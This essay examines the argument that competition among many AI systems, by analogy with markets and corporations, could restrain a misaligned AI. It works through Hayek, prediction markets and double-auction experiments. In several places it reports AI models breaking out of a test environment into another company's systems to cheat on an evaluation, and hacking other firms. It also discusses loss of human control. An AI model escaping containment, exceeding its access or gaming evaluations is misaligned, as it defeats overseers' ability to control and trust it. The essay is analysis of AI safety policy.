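# Markets as distributed intelligence, and competition among AI systems as a safety mechanism

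## The argument from markets to AI safety

In a market, people and firms trade for their own ends, and nobody directs the whole. Some of the people who build, fund or study artificial intelligence see markets as a guide to making it safe. They argue that society already lives with markets and large corporations, which can do far more than any individual, and that competition keeps them tolerable. Competition among many AI systems might likewise keep a dangerous one in check. The argument bears on practical choices, such as whether companies should publish their most capable models for anyone to run, and whether governments should prefer one well-guarded AI project or many.

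The argument has four steps:

1. Markets and corporations solve problems that no individual can solve.
2. Their aims differ from ours, yet we can live with them because rivals, customers and the law restrain them.
3. Advanced AI systems would resemble markets and corporations in the relevant ways.
4. So many competing AI systems would restrain a misaligned one.

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its users or makers did not intend and would reject. Small examples already exist. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to cheat on an evaluation. Superintelligence, in the strict sense, means a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly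 all cognitive tasks. Several people in this debate use the word more loosely, for anything that can do what a lone person cannot, and much of step 3 depends on which sense they mean.

A multipolar world has several AI systems, or owners of AI systems, with comparable power. A singleton is a single AI system or body so powerful that no rival can restrain it. Many arrangements fall between the two. The forum post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of a few governments, each running its own national AI project.

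The word "aims" in step 2 is a figure of speech, since a market has no desires. But prices reward whatever sells, and a factory that can sell its goods while dumping waste in a river will often do so unless someone stops it. Step 2 attributes restraint to rivals, customers and the law, while step 4 relies only on rivals.

### Markets as a form of intelligence

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, holds the strongest version of step 1. In a November 2025 talk at Harvard, reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence is "already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because each can do things that humans cannot do on their own. The talk's abstract, Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For*, also lists markets. One of his examples is kaizen, the system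 that Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave line workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, and the workers then found improvements at their own stations without having to understand the whole car.

Weyl does not take step 4. He thinks digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems then lack the feedback that would keep them stable. Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here—and It's Social* (2025) explains that he therefore sees human participation as the safeguard and rejects the picture of AI as a rival set on overtaking us. He also sees little value in races, and said at Harvard that if two people are racing towards a wall, the winner is the one who swerves.

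Spencer Chubb comes closer to step 3 in *We shouldn’t fear superintelligence because it already exists*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Chubb uses "superintelligent" loosely to mean more intelligent than unorganised humans, and measures intelligence by the ability to produce goods and services. Markets easily meet this definition. Chubb lists four reasons people give for fearing AI: it may be superintelligent, it may improve itself exponentially, it is hard to align, and nobody can see how it works. Chubb argues that markets share all four properties, since world output grows exponentially, monopolies and other market failures show how hard markets are to align, and no one person knows how a pencil gets made. Because humanity has survived centuries of markets, Chubb concludes that the four properties together are not enough to make something an existential threat.

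This argument works against anyone who claims that the four properties are sufficient, but it is much weaker as reassurance, because each property comes in degrees. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes more than twenty years to double, which leaves time to notice a problem and pass a law. Software that improves software might leave far less. A market also stops if people stop trading, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might not need people as workers or customers. Chubb's reassurance is based on the survival record of markets, not on rivalry within them, so even a reader who accepts the whole post has no reason yet to believe step 4.

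In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) puts competition at the centre and calls the market economy "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence". He draws on what he calls Hayek's knowledge problem, the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that the facts needed to run an economy are scattered among people and cannot be given to one planner. He also believes in market discipline, meaning that a seller who loses buyers either learns and changes or leaves the market. His claim that markets prevent monopolies and cartels goes further than step 2, where the law helps prevent them.

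Andreessen adds that markets do not require people to be well intentioned, and quotes Adam Smith on the butcher, the brewer and the baker, who feed us out of self-interest. This is probably the most attractive part of the analogy, because it suggests that AI systems could help us without sharing our values. But Smith's baker sells bread partly because laws against theft and fraud, enforced by someone stronger than he is, stop him from simply taking his customers' money. Andreessen repeats the economist David Friedman's remark that people do things for others only for love, money or force, and says that he would rather stick with money. Whether anyone could stop a very capable AI system from using force is an open question that the analogy does not settle.

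### Many AI systems against a bad one

The idea of AI systems policing one another took public form in December 2015, when Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. According to an account quoted in Greenspun's *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023), the founders weighed a small number of AI systems under big corporations against a large number of independent ones. They chose the latter because they thought independent bots would work together to stop bad bots, much as humans work together to stop evil actors. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that "probably many is good". In a longer extract from that interview, in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*, Musk said he hoped AI would be an extension of each person rather than one large central intelligence.

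Altman supplied the mechanism when Levy asked whether open AI would empower a "Dr. Evil". In his reply, which Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) reproduces, he said that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. If a single AI were a billion times more powerful than anything else, he argued, nothing could counteract a failure. The comparison assumes that most AI systems are on the right side, as most people are, and that none is much stronger than the rest, as no person is much stronger than a crowd.

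Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, attacked both assumptions within days. He argued that if AI went from far below human ability to far above it in a few weeks, the first developer to get there would have no peers, even if everyone else had a copy of last month's system. He also objected that Musk and Altman kept discussing who would use a superintelligence as if controlling one were easy. If control is hard, publishing the designs lets the most careless developer set the pace. Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan would make sense if progress turned out to be slow and control easy.

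Eleven years later, the objection about speed has so far not held up, since no laboratory has pulled far ahead of its rivals. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's own xAI all released new models within about a month of one another in the summer of 2026. The objection about control looks stronger, given what happened at Hugging Face.

Musk's position has changed a great deal since 2015. Hagy (2023) recounts that he once proposed taking control of OpenAI himself to catch up with the technology giants. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, he described OpenAI as a counterweight to Google that had sped up AI, which he had not intended (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). He now thinks humans are unlikely to be in control in ten years, and compares their position to that of chimpanzees living alongside people.

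He still trusts rivalry, but between companies. He proposes that the leading laboratories talk every few weeks and give one another a week or two of early access to new models, because "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would act only if a company failed to deal with a security problem that a rival had flagged. This is closer to step 2 than to step 4, since the reviewers would be firms with reputations to lose. Rivals have good reason to look for faults, but they also have reason to exaggerate them, or to go easy on a competitor that will soon review their own models.

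Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has made the case most fully. In July 2024 he published an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, to accompany a model that anyone could download. He argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check bad actors. A year later he was warier, which Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. He moved back toward openness in August 2026, when Meta released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, and he said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others were talking about.

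His essay of that month, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, comes closest to stating step 4 in full. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong on the merits, but if everyone had one, the courts would work better than they do now. Similarly, he argues that a single owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would harden every system. To address misaligned AI, he proposes that as many people and businesses as possible run agents that "check and compete with each other" as participants in an economy do, with several leading laboratories whose models have different values.

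Zuckerberg also describes how this could break down. He writes that an AI system that improves itself might get 100 times or more intelligence from each unit of electric power. At that ratio, a system running on 1% of the world's computing power would have the equivalent of 100 units of ordinary computing, against 99 for everyone else combined. Zuckerberg hopes that several laboratories reach this stage at about the same time, though he admits there is no clear reason to expect the resulting systems to be benevolent. He also wants people to keep directing the large majority of computing power, but by his own figure this would offer little protection. If people directed 80% of the total and self-improving systems ran on the other 20%, the systems would still lead by 2,000 to 80, unless their efficiency gains spread quickly to everyone else.

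A further difficulty is Zuckerberg's assumption that people will not adopt agents that act against their interests. He concludes that once billions of people use and scrutinise agents, the problem of alignment to individuals will have been solved. But people adopt many products whose workings they cannot inspect, and a capable system with different goals would have reason to behave well while people were deciding whether to trust it. The argument from markets is most interesting when it offers safety even though nobody knows how to align any single system, but Zuckerberg's version needs aligned agents from the start.

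Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report two differing replies to the essay. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, pointed to recent cases of AI models, including one of Meta's, hacking other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open models, but said that only Meta would gain if everyone used systems of Meta's design. Lane wants as much competition as possible. Competition matters for safety as well as for business, because a billion agents built on one company's model are more like copies of one another than rivals.

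### Three separate claims

People who make the argument often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that rivalry improves what users get. If several companies offer AI assistants, a dissatisfied user can leave, so each company has a reason to serve users well. Andreessen's claim about market discipline is of this kind. Such discipline requires only that users can tell good service from bad, but it does not constrain a system that does not care about losing customers.

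Altman's answer about Dr. Evil concerns a different question, whether rivalry stops a dangerous system. Rivalry can do this only if the other systems or their owners notice the danger in time, are willing to act, and are strong enough to win. In markets, firms displace a bad competitor over years, and the competitor does not usually respond by hacking them.

The most ambitious claim is that rivalry keeps humans in charge. This could be false even if AI systems checked one another perfectly. Rival empires held each other in balance for long periods while the people they ruled had no say, and two AI systems could reach a similar stalemate in which neither took instructions from anybody. Musk's present position shows that a person can accept one claim and reject another, since he expects competitors to keep each other honest and also expects people to lose control. Zuckerberg moves between all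 three claims. His example of a superintelligent lawyer mostly concerns what users get, his example of hacking concerns stopping an attacker, and his discussion of how computing power is divided concerns who is in charge.

A more modest defence claims only that a multipolar world would be safer than a singleton. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* concedes that a multipolar world could be unstable, and that competition can trap everyone in behaviour that leaves them all worse off. But it argues that a singleton could permanently lock in one set of values, and that the fight to control it would favour ruthless people. A singleton would also be a single point of failure, with fewer outsiders testing it for deception.

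The argument could still fail in four ways. Supposed rivals could collude against the people their rivalry should protect, a danger that the engineer Eric Drexler has tried to design around. They could share flaws, because they learned from the same data or from one another, and so fail in the same way at the same time. All the other systems together could be unable to stop one system, either because it had become much more powerful than they were or because attack had become much easier than defence. Or competition could favour developers who skimp on safety and systems that are good at gaining power.

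## How prices combine scattered knowledge

The claim that markets solve problems no individual can solve owes most to Hayek's knowledge problem, which Andreessen also draws on. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) pointed out that each person knows only a few of the facts needed to find the best use of resources, and that some of what one person believes contradicts what others believe. He noted that economic theory usually starts by assuming that somebody knows what everyone wants, which resources exist and what people can make with them. Anyone who knew all this could find the best use of the resources by logic alone.

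Hayek granted that a panel of experts might hold most of a society's scientific knowledge, but he was more interested in knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which cargo boats are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine stands idle. Such facts go out of date quickly. They are also lost in statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions. But that man also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, which Hayek thought he learns from prices.

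### The tin example

Hayek asks the reader to suppose that tin has become scarcer, either because of a new use or because a source of supply has gone. For example, a mine closure might raise the price from $30 to $40 a kilogram (Hayek gives no figures, so these are invented).

| Who | What they know | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A metal trader | The mine has closed | Buys tin early, which pushes up the price |
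| A toy maker | Another metal would do the same job for $35 | Switches to the other metal |
| An electronics firm | Nothing under $90 could replace the tin in its solder | Keeps buying tin |
| The owner of a disused mine | Digging there would cost $37 a kilogram | Reopens the mine |
| A window maker who never buys tin | The toy maker's new metal now costs a little more | Uses slightly less of it |

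Only the trader knows why tin became scarce. Everyone else can respond using its price and some knowledge of their own business. The remaining tin goes to the firm that would find it hardest to replace, although nobody has compared the electronics firm's needs with the toy maker's. The firms would have done the same things if the cause had been a new use for tin, and Hayek thought it very significant that the cause makes no difference. He likened the price system to a telecommunications system in which producers watch a few pointers, as an engineer watches dials.

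He also argued that even a single planner who had all the facts would need something like prices. The planner could not rethink the whole economy every time one thing changed, so they would give each resource a number showing how much depended on it.

Hayek claimed only that people "move in the right direction", not that the results are perfect, and he accepted that the system works less well when prices are slow to change. Prices also leave out the cause of a change, so a toy maker who sees tin at $40 cannot tell whether a closed mine or a false rumour raised the price, and will switch metals in either case.

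In the tin example, somebody already knows each of the relevant facts. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translation of a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) argued that competition also discovers facts that would otherwise "remain unknown or at least would not be used". Suppose two people open restaurants on the same street, one selling noodles and the other pies. Nobody, including a planning office, can be sure beforehand which one the street will support. If one has closed a year later and the other is still open, everybody can see which one the street supported.

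This kind of discovery needs failures, so it works best when failures are small. A failed restaurant hurts its owner and a few staff, but a failed experiment with a very capable AI system might hurt many people who had no part in it. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, notes that Hayek's followers credit competition with creating new knowledge through innovation as well as using existing knowledge. But innovation also brings products whose effects nobody understands. Sales show quickly whether people want a product, but builders bought asbestos for decades before most of them learned that it damaged their lungs.

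### How betting can pool beliefs

In prediction markets, researchers can prove that prices combine people's beliefs and say exactly how. Traders in these markets buy and sell shares that pay $1 if some event happens and nothing if it does not. If a share costs 60 cents, traders usually read the price as a 60% chance. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) examines how accurate such a price would be if every trader used the Kelly rule to decide how much to stake.

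The Kelly rule sets the fraction of wealth to stake on each bet so that wealth grows fastest over many bets. Someone who stakes everything on each favourable bet maximises expected profit but will almost certainly go bankrupt, while someone who always stakes one dollar gets no compound growth. If a bettor believes the probability is p and the price is m, they stake (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on the event when p is higher than m, and (m − p)/m against it when p is lower.

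When everyone follows the rule, purchases and sales balance at one price, which is the average of the bettors' beliefs weighted by their wealth. Suppose an optimist believes the probability is 0.8, a pessimist believes it is 0.4, and each has $1. The price is then 0.6. The optimist stakes (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or half a dollar, which buys 0.83 shares at 60 cents each. The pessimist stakes (0.6 − 0.4)/0.6, or a third of a dollar. Shares in the event not happening cost 40 cents, so the pessimist also gets 0.83 shares, and the two bets match.

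If the event happens, the optimist has the 50 cents held back plus a payout of 83 cents, or $1.33, and the pessimist has 67 cents. If they then bet on another event of the same kind with the same beliefs, the new price is (1.33 × 0.8 + 0.67 × 0.4)/2, or 0.67. If the first event doesn't happen, the optimist has $0.50 and the pessimist $1.50, and the next price is 0.50.

These changes match Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The optimist gave the event a probability of 0.8, and the two bettors' average was 0.6. A statistician who initially thought the two bettors equally likely to be right would, when the event happens, raise the probability that the optimist is right from 1/2 to 1/2 × 0.8/0.6 = 2/3, which is also the optimist's new share of the money. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this match holds for any number of Kelly bettors with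 any beliefs. The bettors don't need to know Bayes' rule or learn anything for this to happen.

They also prove a limit on how much less accurate the market can be than its best bettor. They measure accuracy by log loss, a penalty that grows as the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome falls. Over any number of rounds, the market's total penalty exceeds the best bettor's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that bettor's starting share of the wealth. With 100 equally rich bettors, the gap is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, which is less than 0.005 a round over 1,000 rounds. The limit holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

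The researchers also simulated 100 bettors with random, fixed beliefs who bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of one half. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the observed frequency of the event. After 15 rounds, the event had happened 10 times, and the richest bettors were those who believed its probability was about two thirds.

The guarantee only compares the market with its best member, so if everyone is badly wrong, the price will be too. In the example with two bettors, the price can never rise above 0.8, even if the event happens every time. A good forecaster who starts out poor also takes a long time to influence the price. Real traders often do not follow the Kelly rule, and Beygelzimer and colleagues say that no general description covers markets without Kelly bettors. If the best forecasters bet unwisely, worse forecasters who follow the rule may end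 up with their money. The process also depends on repeated payouts. Someone who bet that an AI system would seize power might be right and still be unable to collect, so on that question money would not flow to the people with the best judgement.

### Traders who bid at random

Kelly bettors manage their money skillfully. A famous experiment tested how much a market depends on its traders' skill by taking nearly all of it away. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) recounts that Shyam Sunder taught a course on trading programs at Carnegie Mellon University after the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on computer trading. His students wrote programs to trade against one another and asked him for one to compete with. He and his colleague Dan Gode wrote a single line of code that picked prices at random.

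The market had twelve traders, six buyers and six sellers. Each buyer had a private list of what units of an unnamed good were worth to them, and each seller had a private list of costs. Any trader could announce a price at any time, and a trade took place whenever a buyer's bid met a seller's asking price. Economists call this a double auction. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the three groups that Gode and Sunder compared under five different patterns of supply and demand:

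- business students, who traded however they liked;
- "unconstrained" programs, which picked any whole number from 1 to 200 at random;
- "constrained" programs, which also picked at random but never offered a price at which they would lose money.

Gode and Sunder judged each market by its efficiency, meaning the traders' total gains as a share of the maximum possible. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, uses an example to show why this is a demanding test. Five buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The best outcome pairs the buyer at 10 with the seller at 1, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 3, and the buyer at 6 with the seller at 5, for gains of 9, 5 and 1, or 15 in total. But the buyer at 10 could instead trade with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on down the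 list. Nobody would lose money, but the five trades would gain only 1 each, or 5 in total, and efficiency would be 33%.

The students' markets and the constrained programs' markets both reached an efficiency of about 99%. Unconstrained programs did worse, and their prices never settled. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. They had suspected an error and spent months looking for one, but none of the many bugs they found in their software changed the result.

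The rules produce this result by giving priority to the highest bid, so a unit tends to go to the buyer who values it more. For example, a buyer who values a unit at 10 and bids at random between 0 and 10 will usually outbid a buyer who values it at 2. In a simple model, Sunder estimates that efficiency could fall to almost nothing without a price system. If traders must honour their bids, and better bids come first, average efficiency is at least 75% even in the worst case. If both buyers and sellers can name prices, and trading goes on for many rounds, that minimum rises to 81%.

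Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the result for prices is more fragile. When supply and demand are not symmetrical, random traders' average price can be well away from the equilibrium price, where the amount people want to buy equals the amount others want to sell. Suppose sellers have more to sell than buyers want, and every seller has a cost of $50. Competition should push the price down to $50. But a random seller never asks for less than $50 and usually asks for much more, so the average price stays too high. When Cliff and Bruten gave their traders a simple form of machine learning, the results were significantly closer to those of human traders.

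Gjerstad and Shachat make a broader criticism in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. Gode and Sunder had described the ban on losing trades as a budget constraint that the market imposes. But the organisers of a real market could not enforce such a ban, because they do not know what a good is worth to each buyer. Traders have to refuse bad deals themselves, which requires a little rationality. Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute that random traders' prices converge at all. The typical standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with constrained random programs, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with programs that used past bids to estimate which offers others would accept.

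These criticisms don't undermine the finding of high efficiency, because a trade at an odd price produces the same total gain, divided differently between buyer and seller. But the efficiency didn't come from the rules alone. Each constrained program used its own costs or values to trade, which is the kind of local knowledge Hayek had in mind. The programs also couldn't break the rules by taking goods without paying or going back on a bid. Sunder's results therefore support the view that much of a market's intelligence lies in its rules when traders cannot break them.

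### Whether a computer could supply the prices

Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke argue in the Wall Street Journal's *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* (2025) that a powerful AI system could not replace the market by working out prices itself. Their main reason, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025), is that prices come into being when people bid against one another for scarce things, and entrepreneurs keep changing them by trying out new ideas, so prices are not facts about the world that a computer can collect. They use the economist Ludwig von Mises's example of a planner who has to send steel either to railways or to hospitals. Engineers can tell the planner how many tonnes each would need, but unless people buy and sell steel, the planner has no price with which to work out whether sending it to the railways adds value or destroys it.

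The experiments above fit this argument. Gode and Sunder's programs arrived at useful prices because the experimenters had given them costs and values, and researchers had assigned the simulated bettors their beliefs. Outside a laboratory, nobody has a list of everyone's costs, values and beliefs. Hayek made a similar point against the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who had written that when consumers value consumer goods, they thereby also value the means of producing them. Hayek answered that this follows only for a mind that already knows all the facts.

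Still, Tupy and Boettke's argument is stronger against a planner who ignores markets than against one who watches people closely. An AI system could estimate what people would pay from their past purchases, and some economists think that AI will weaken the knowledge problem by making local knowledge easier to gather in one place. But past purchases reveal little about products that do not exist yet, and the person whose willingness to pay is being guessed loses nothing if the guess is wrong. Acemoglu (2023) calls the hope that AI could make central planning work an interesting thought experiment, but only a superficial critique of Hayek.

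Alex Tabarrok, the economist who wrote the Marginal Revolution post, adds that AI systems will themselves buy and sell. Any system that tried to plan the economy would have to predict millions of others, and the economy would grow more complex as AI systems grew more powerful. Tabarrok acknowledges that this assumes no AI system gets far ahead of the rest. The safety argument depends on the same assumption, so his point cannot support it.

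### What a market optimises

A market's efficiency, even at 99%, measures total gains in money and, as Sunder notes, doesn't account for who receives them. People with more money also have more influence over who gets the goods. Suppose 100 doses of a medicine are for sale. Ten sick people with $100 each spend half their money on it, and one person with $10,000 spends 5% on it for a cosmetic use. Each side spends $500, so the price is $10 a dose. The ten sick people get five doses each, and the rich person gets fifty. The prediction market has the same bias, since a rich bettor's belief moves the price more than a poor bettor's.

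Gains from trade also leave out the effects on anyone who is not trading. If a buyer values a product at $10 and it costs $6 to make, the trade gains $4. If making it also does $7 of damage to people downstream, everyone together is $3 worse off, but the trade still counts as a success in the auction. A $7 tax would raise the cost to $13 and stop the trade, but somebody outside the market has to notice the damage and have the power to impose the tax. This is a concern for the safety argument because someone who buys an AI service pays for its usefulness and not for most of the risk it creates for others.

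### How a market differs from an agent

Nobody in a market needs to aim at the overall result. Hayek stressed that people had stumbled on the price system without designing it, and that it works without anyone's conscious control. Individual traders have plans, but the price system has no goal of its own, so it doesn't look for ways around obstacles as an agent would. If a government bans lead in paint, the price of lead falls and painters buy something else. Any lobbying against the ban would come from people with a stake in it, such as lead producers.

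A double auction reliably reaches nearly the highest possible gains and so acts as if it wanted them, but it doesn't look for other ways to reach them when conditions change, whereas a chess program that loses its queen still looks for a way to win. If traders no longer had to honour their bids, the gains would fall, and nothing would restore them unless the traders or organisers acted. Similarly, the Kelly market has something like a belief, which it revises as well as a good statistician would, but it does nothing with that belief.

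Markets can do harm without having a goal, as the medicine and the polluted river show. But because a market has no goal, a government can change what it produces by changing the rules, and only people and firms will resist. An AI system that pursues goals may be different. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation had met an obstacle and found a way round it. We can therefore learn little about such systems from the long experience of living with prices, which Chubb finds reassuring. Corporations are a closer comparison because they make plans and resist people who try to stop them.

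## Corporations as superintelligences, and what keeps them in check

The economist Robin Hanson bases much of his view of AI risk on the resemblance between companies and capable AI systems. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he writes that large organisations are in effect "super-intelligences" compared with individual people. He says they are hard to control, but that "competition between orgs keeps them tolerable", and he expects the same of companies that run on AI. This raises the questions of whether a corporation is a superintelligence in a sense that tells us anything about AI, and whether competition is what has kept corporations tolerable.

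### What a corporation can do that a person cannot

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on tasks that they can divide and do in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice, much as humans can do things that are beyond other animals.

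AISafety.info, a site that answers common questions about AI risk, compares corporations with Nick Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality). Corporations come closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserves that term for groups much more powerful than any that exist today. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity.

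Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI, makes a more detailed comparison in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone, because different people can work on the wings, the engines and the wiring. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a match of the board game Go in 2010, it would have lost to the world champion, because the rest of its staff could have added little to the play of its strongest player.

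Yudkowsky's other example is a 1999 internet chess game between Garry Kasparov, then widely considered the best player in the world, and more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but the crowd played far better than its average member could have. Its tenth move had never appeared in a recorded game, and Kasparov wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game. Much of the credit goes to Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old who was already the US women's champion. She kept a running record of everyone's analysis, and the voters followed her recommendation on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth. Good organisation brought the crowd near the level of its best members, but not above the world champion.

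Extra people help little on tasks like this. Suppose the quality of one person's idea for solving a problem follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If a company asks ten people, the best idea will score about 131 on average. With 100 people it will score about 150, and with 1,000 about 165, so the last 900 people add only 15 points. These figures overstate what a company would get, because colleagues with similar training tend to have similar ideas, and because somebody has to recognise the best one. When the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, professional commentators at first thought one of its best moves was a mistake, and a committee would probably have voted against it.

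Organisations also cannot think faster than their members. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online group reading Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can try to stop the thief straight away, but the company is only acting on decisions its managers made months or years earlier about where to put staff and what to tell them. Software does not have to be this slow. The notes give Bostrom's figure that digital components can be ten million times faster than neurons. Even an AI system that thought only 1,000 times faster than a person would have 250 years of thinking time between quarterly board meetings.

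Yudkowsky also thinks that companies usually plan less cleverly than their smartest employee. Outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following, and a company's share price often falls after its managers do something stupid. Companies also do little to improve how they think. Very few have set up prediction markets among their staff, and Yudkowsky suspects that the results would embarrass overconfident managers. No company can rewrite its employees' brains, but an AI system might be able to rewrite its own algorithms.

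A corporation can do far more than a person, but it isn't faster and is seldom much smarter. This is one reason governments can cope with corporations. Regulators may take years to find out what a company has done, but they can understand the scheme once they see it, because people like them thought of it. Experience with corporations is good evidence about large numbers of AI systems working at a human level, but weak evidence about superintelligence in the strict sense.

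### What people conclude from the comparison

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) says he thinks that corporations are the real danger. He uses Elon Musk's example of an AI system that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that a machine clever enough to do this could not step back and ask whether it was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations already behave this way. Their managers may be capable of such reflection, but under capitalism they are expected to let the market decide what is good. He worried more about Google, Facebook and Amazon than about such a machine, and thought these companies had escaped antitrust action because they did not raise prices for consumers. Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, made a similar comparison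 in a talk the same month, which Boing Boing (2017) summarised with the phrase "slow AIs".

Scott Alexander replied in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, published on Slate Star Codex. He agreed that corporations and future AI systems are alike in that both may pursue one goal and ignore everything else that people value. Everyone who works at Facebook knows that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, for example, but the company has no incentive to act on this. He objected, however, that AI's resemblance to something dangerous cannot show that AI is safe. Stars resemble fusion power plants, but nobody concludes from this that people will never build a fusion plant. He also rejected the idea that billionaires were projecting their own ruthlessness onto machines, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky had warned about AI before Silicon Valley's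 billionaires took an interest.

Some of Alexander's readers answered that Chiang was writing about capitalism and had no quarrel with people who worry about AI. They were only partly right, because Chiang also argued that fears of AI reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue, and that a superintelligent system ought to realise that covering the planet with strawberries was a bad idea. But his own account of corporations undermines this hope. If managers who can see the harm carry on because the market rewards them, then understanding what people want isn't enough to make anyone act on it, and the same could be true of an AI system. Chiang's point about market dominance is more troubling for the safety argument. If the largest companies already escape their rivals, then competition is not keeping them in check as Hanson says it does.

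The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compare corporations with language models rather than with the superintelligence of science fiction. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), Shalizi argued that the Singularity, the moment when technology is supposed to transform human life beyond recognition, happened in the industrial revolution and was over by 1918. Farrell develops the idea in *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), arguing that markets, bureaucracies and democracies each compress more knowledge than any mind could hold into something people can use, such as a price, a category on a form or an election result, and that language models do the same with written text. *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on Shalizi's blog Three-Toed Sloth, adds the corporation to this family and calls language models "recent and still-minor members" of it.

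From this, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues concluded in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that language models are not agents, and that making them larger will not turn them into agents. Farrell and Shalizi repeat in *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that it is a category error to see them as agents in the making. This view has become hard to maintain since the break-in at Hugging Face, which a cultural technology such as a library catalogue could not have carried out.

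Farrell and colleagues' historical argument does not depend on what language models are. They point out that people tempered earlier technologies of this kind by building institutions around them, such as libel laws for print and deposit insurance for banks. This took sustained work by people inside and outside the industries concerned. In *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, the economist Brad DeLong quotes Farrell and Shalizi's view that people gain some freedom by "setting one against another", using bureaucracy to limit markets, democracy to hold bureaucrats accountable, and markets and bureaucracies to limit democracy.

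This is a different kind of balance from the one Altman and Zuckerberg describe. An agency that regulates chemical companies gets its money from taxes, so its staff don't share the managers' temptation to dump waste cheaply. Many AI systems that learned from similar data and serve similar customers would be more like a group of chemical companies than a regulator.

Hanson is the most optimistic. Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023) quotes his prediction that AI will look like "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AI systems, and law and competition push them to behave. He accepts that some AI ventures would suffer something like a coup, but thinks humanity would do fine if each venture were only a small part of the world. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that our ability to manage groups of humans tells us very little about managing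 something far more intelligent than any group. In the comments, a defender of Hanson's view objected that this argument is circular, because a system's superintelligence cannot explain why its owners missed its early growth, when it was not yet superintelligent. Another commenter answered that developers had no good way to measure which abilities were dangerous, and that many would carry on training even if they did.

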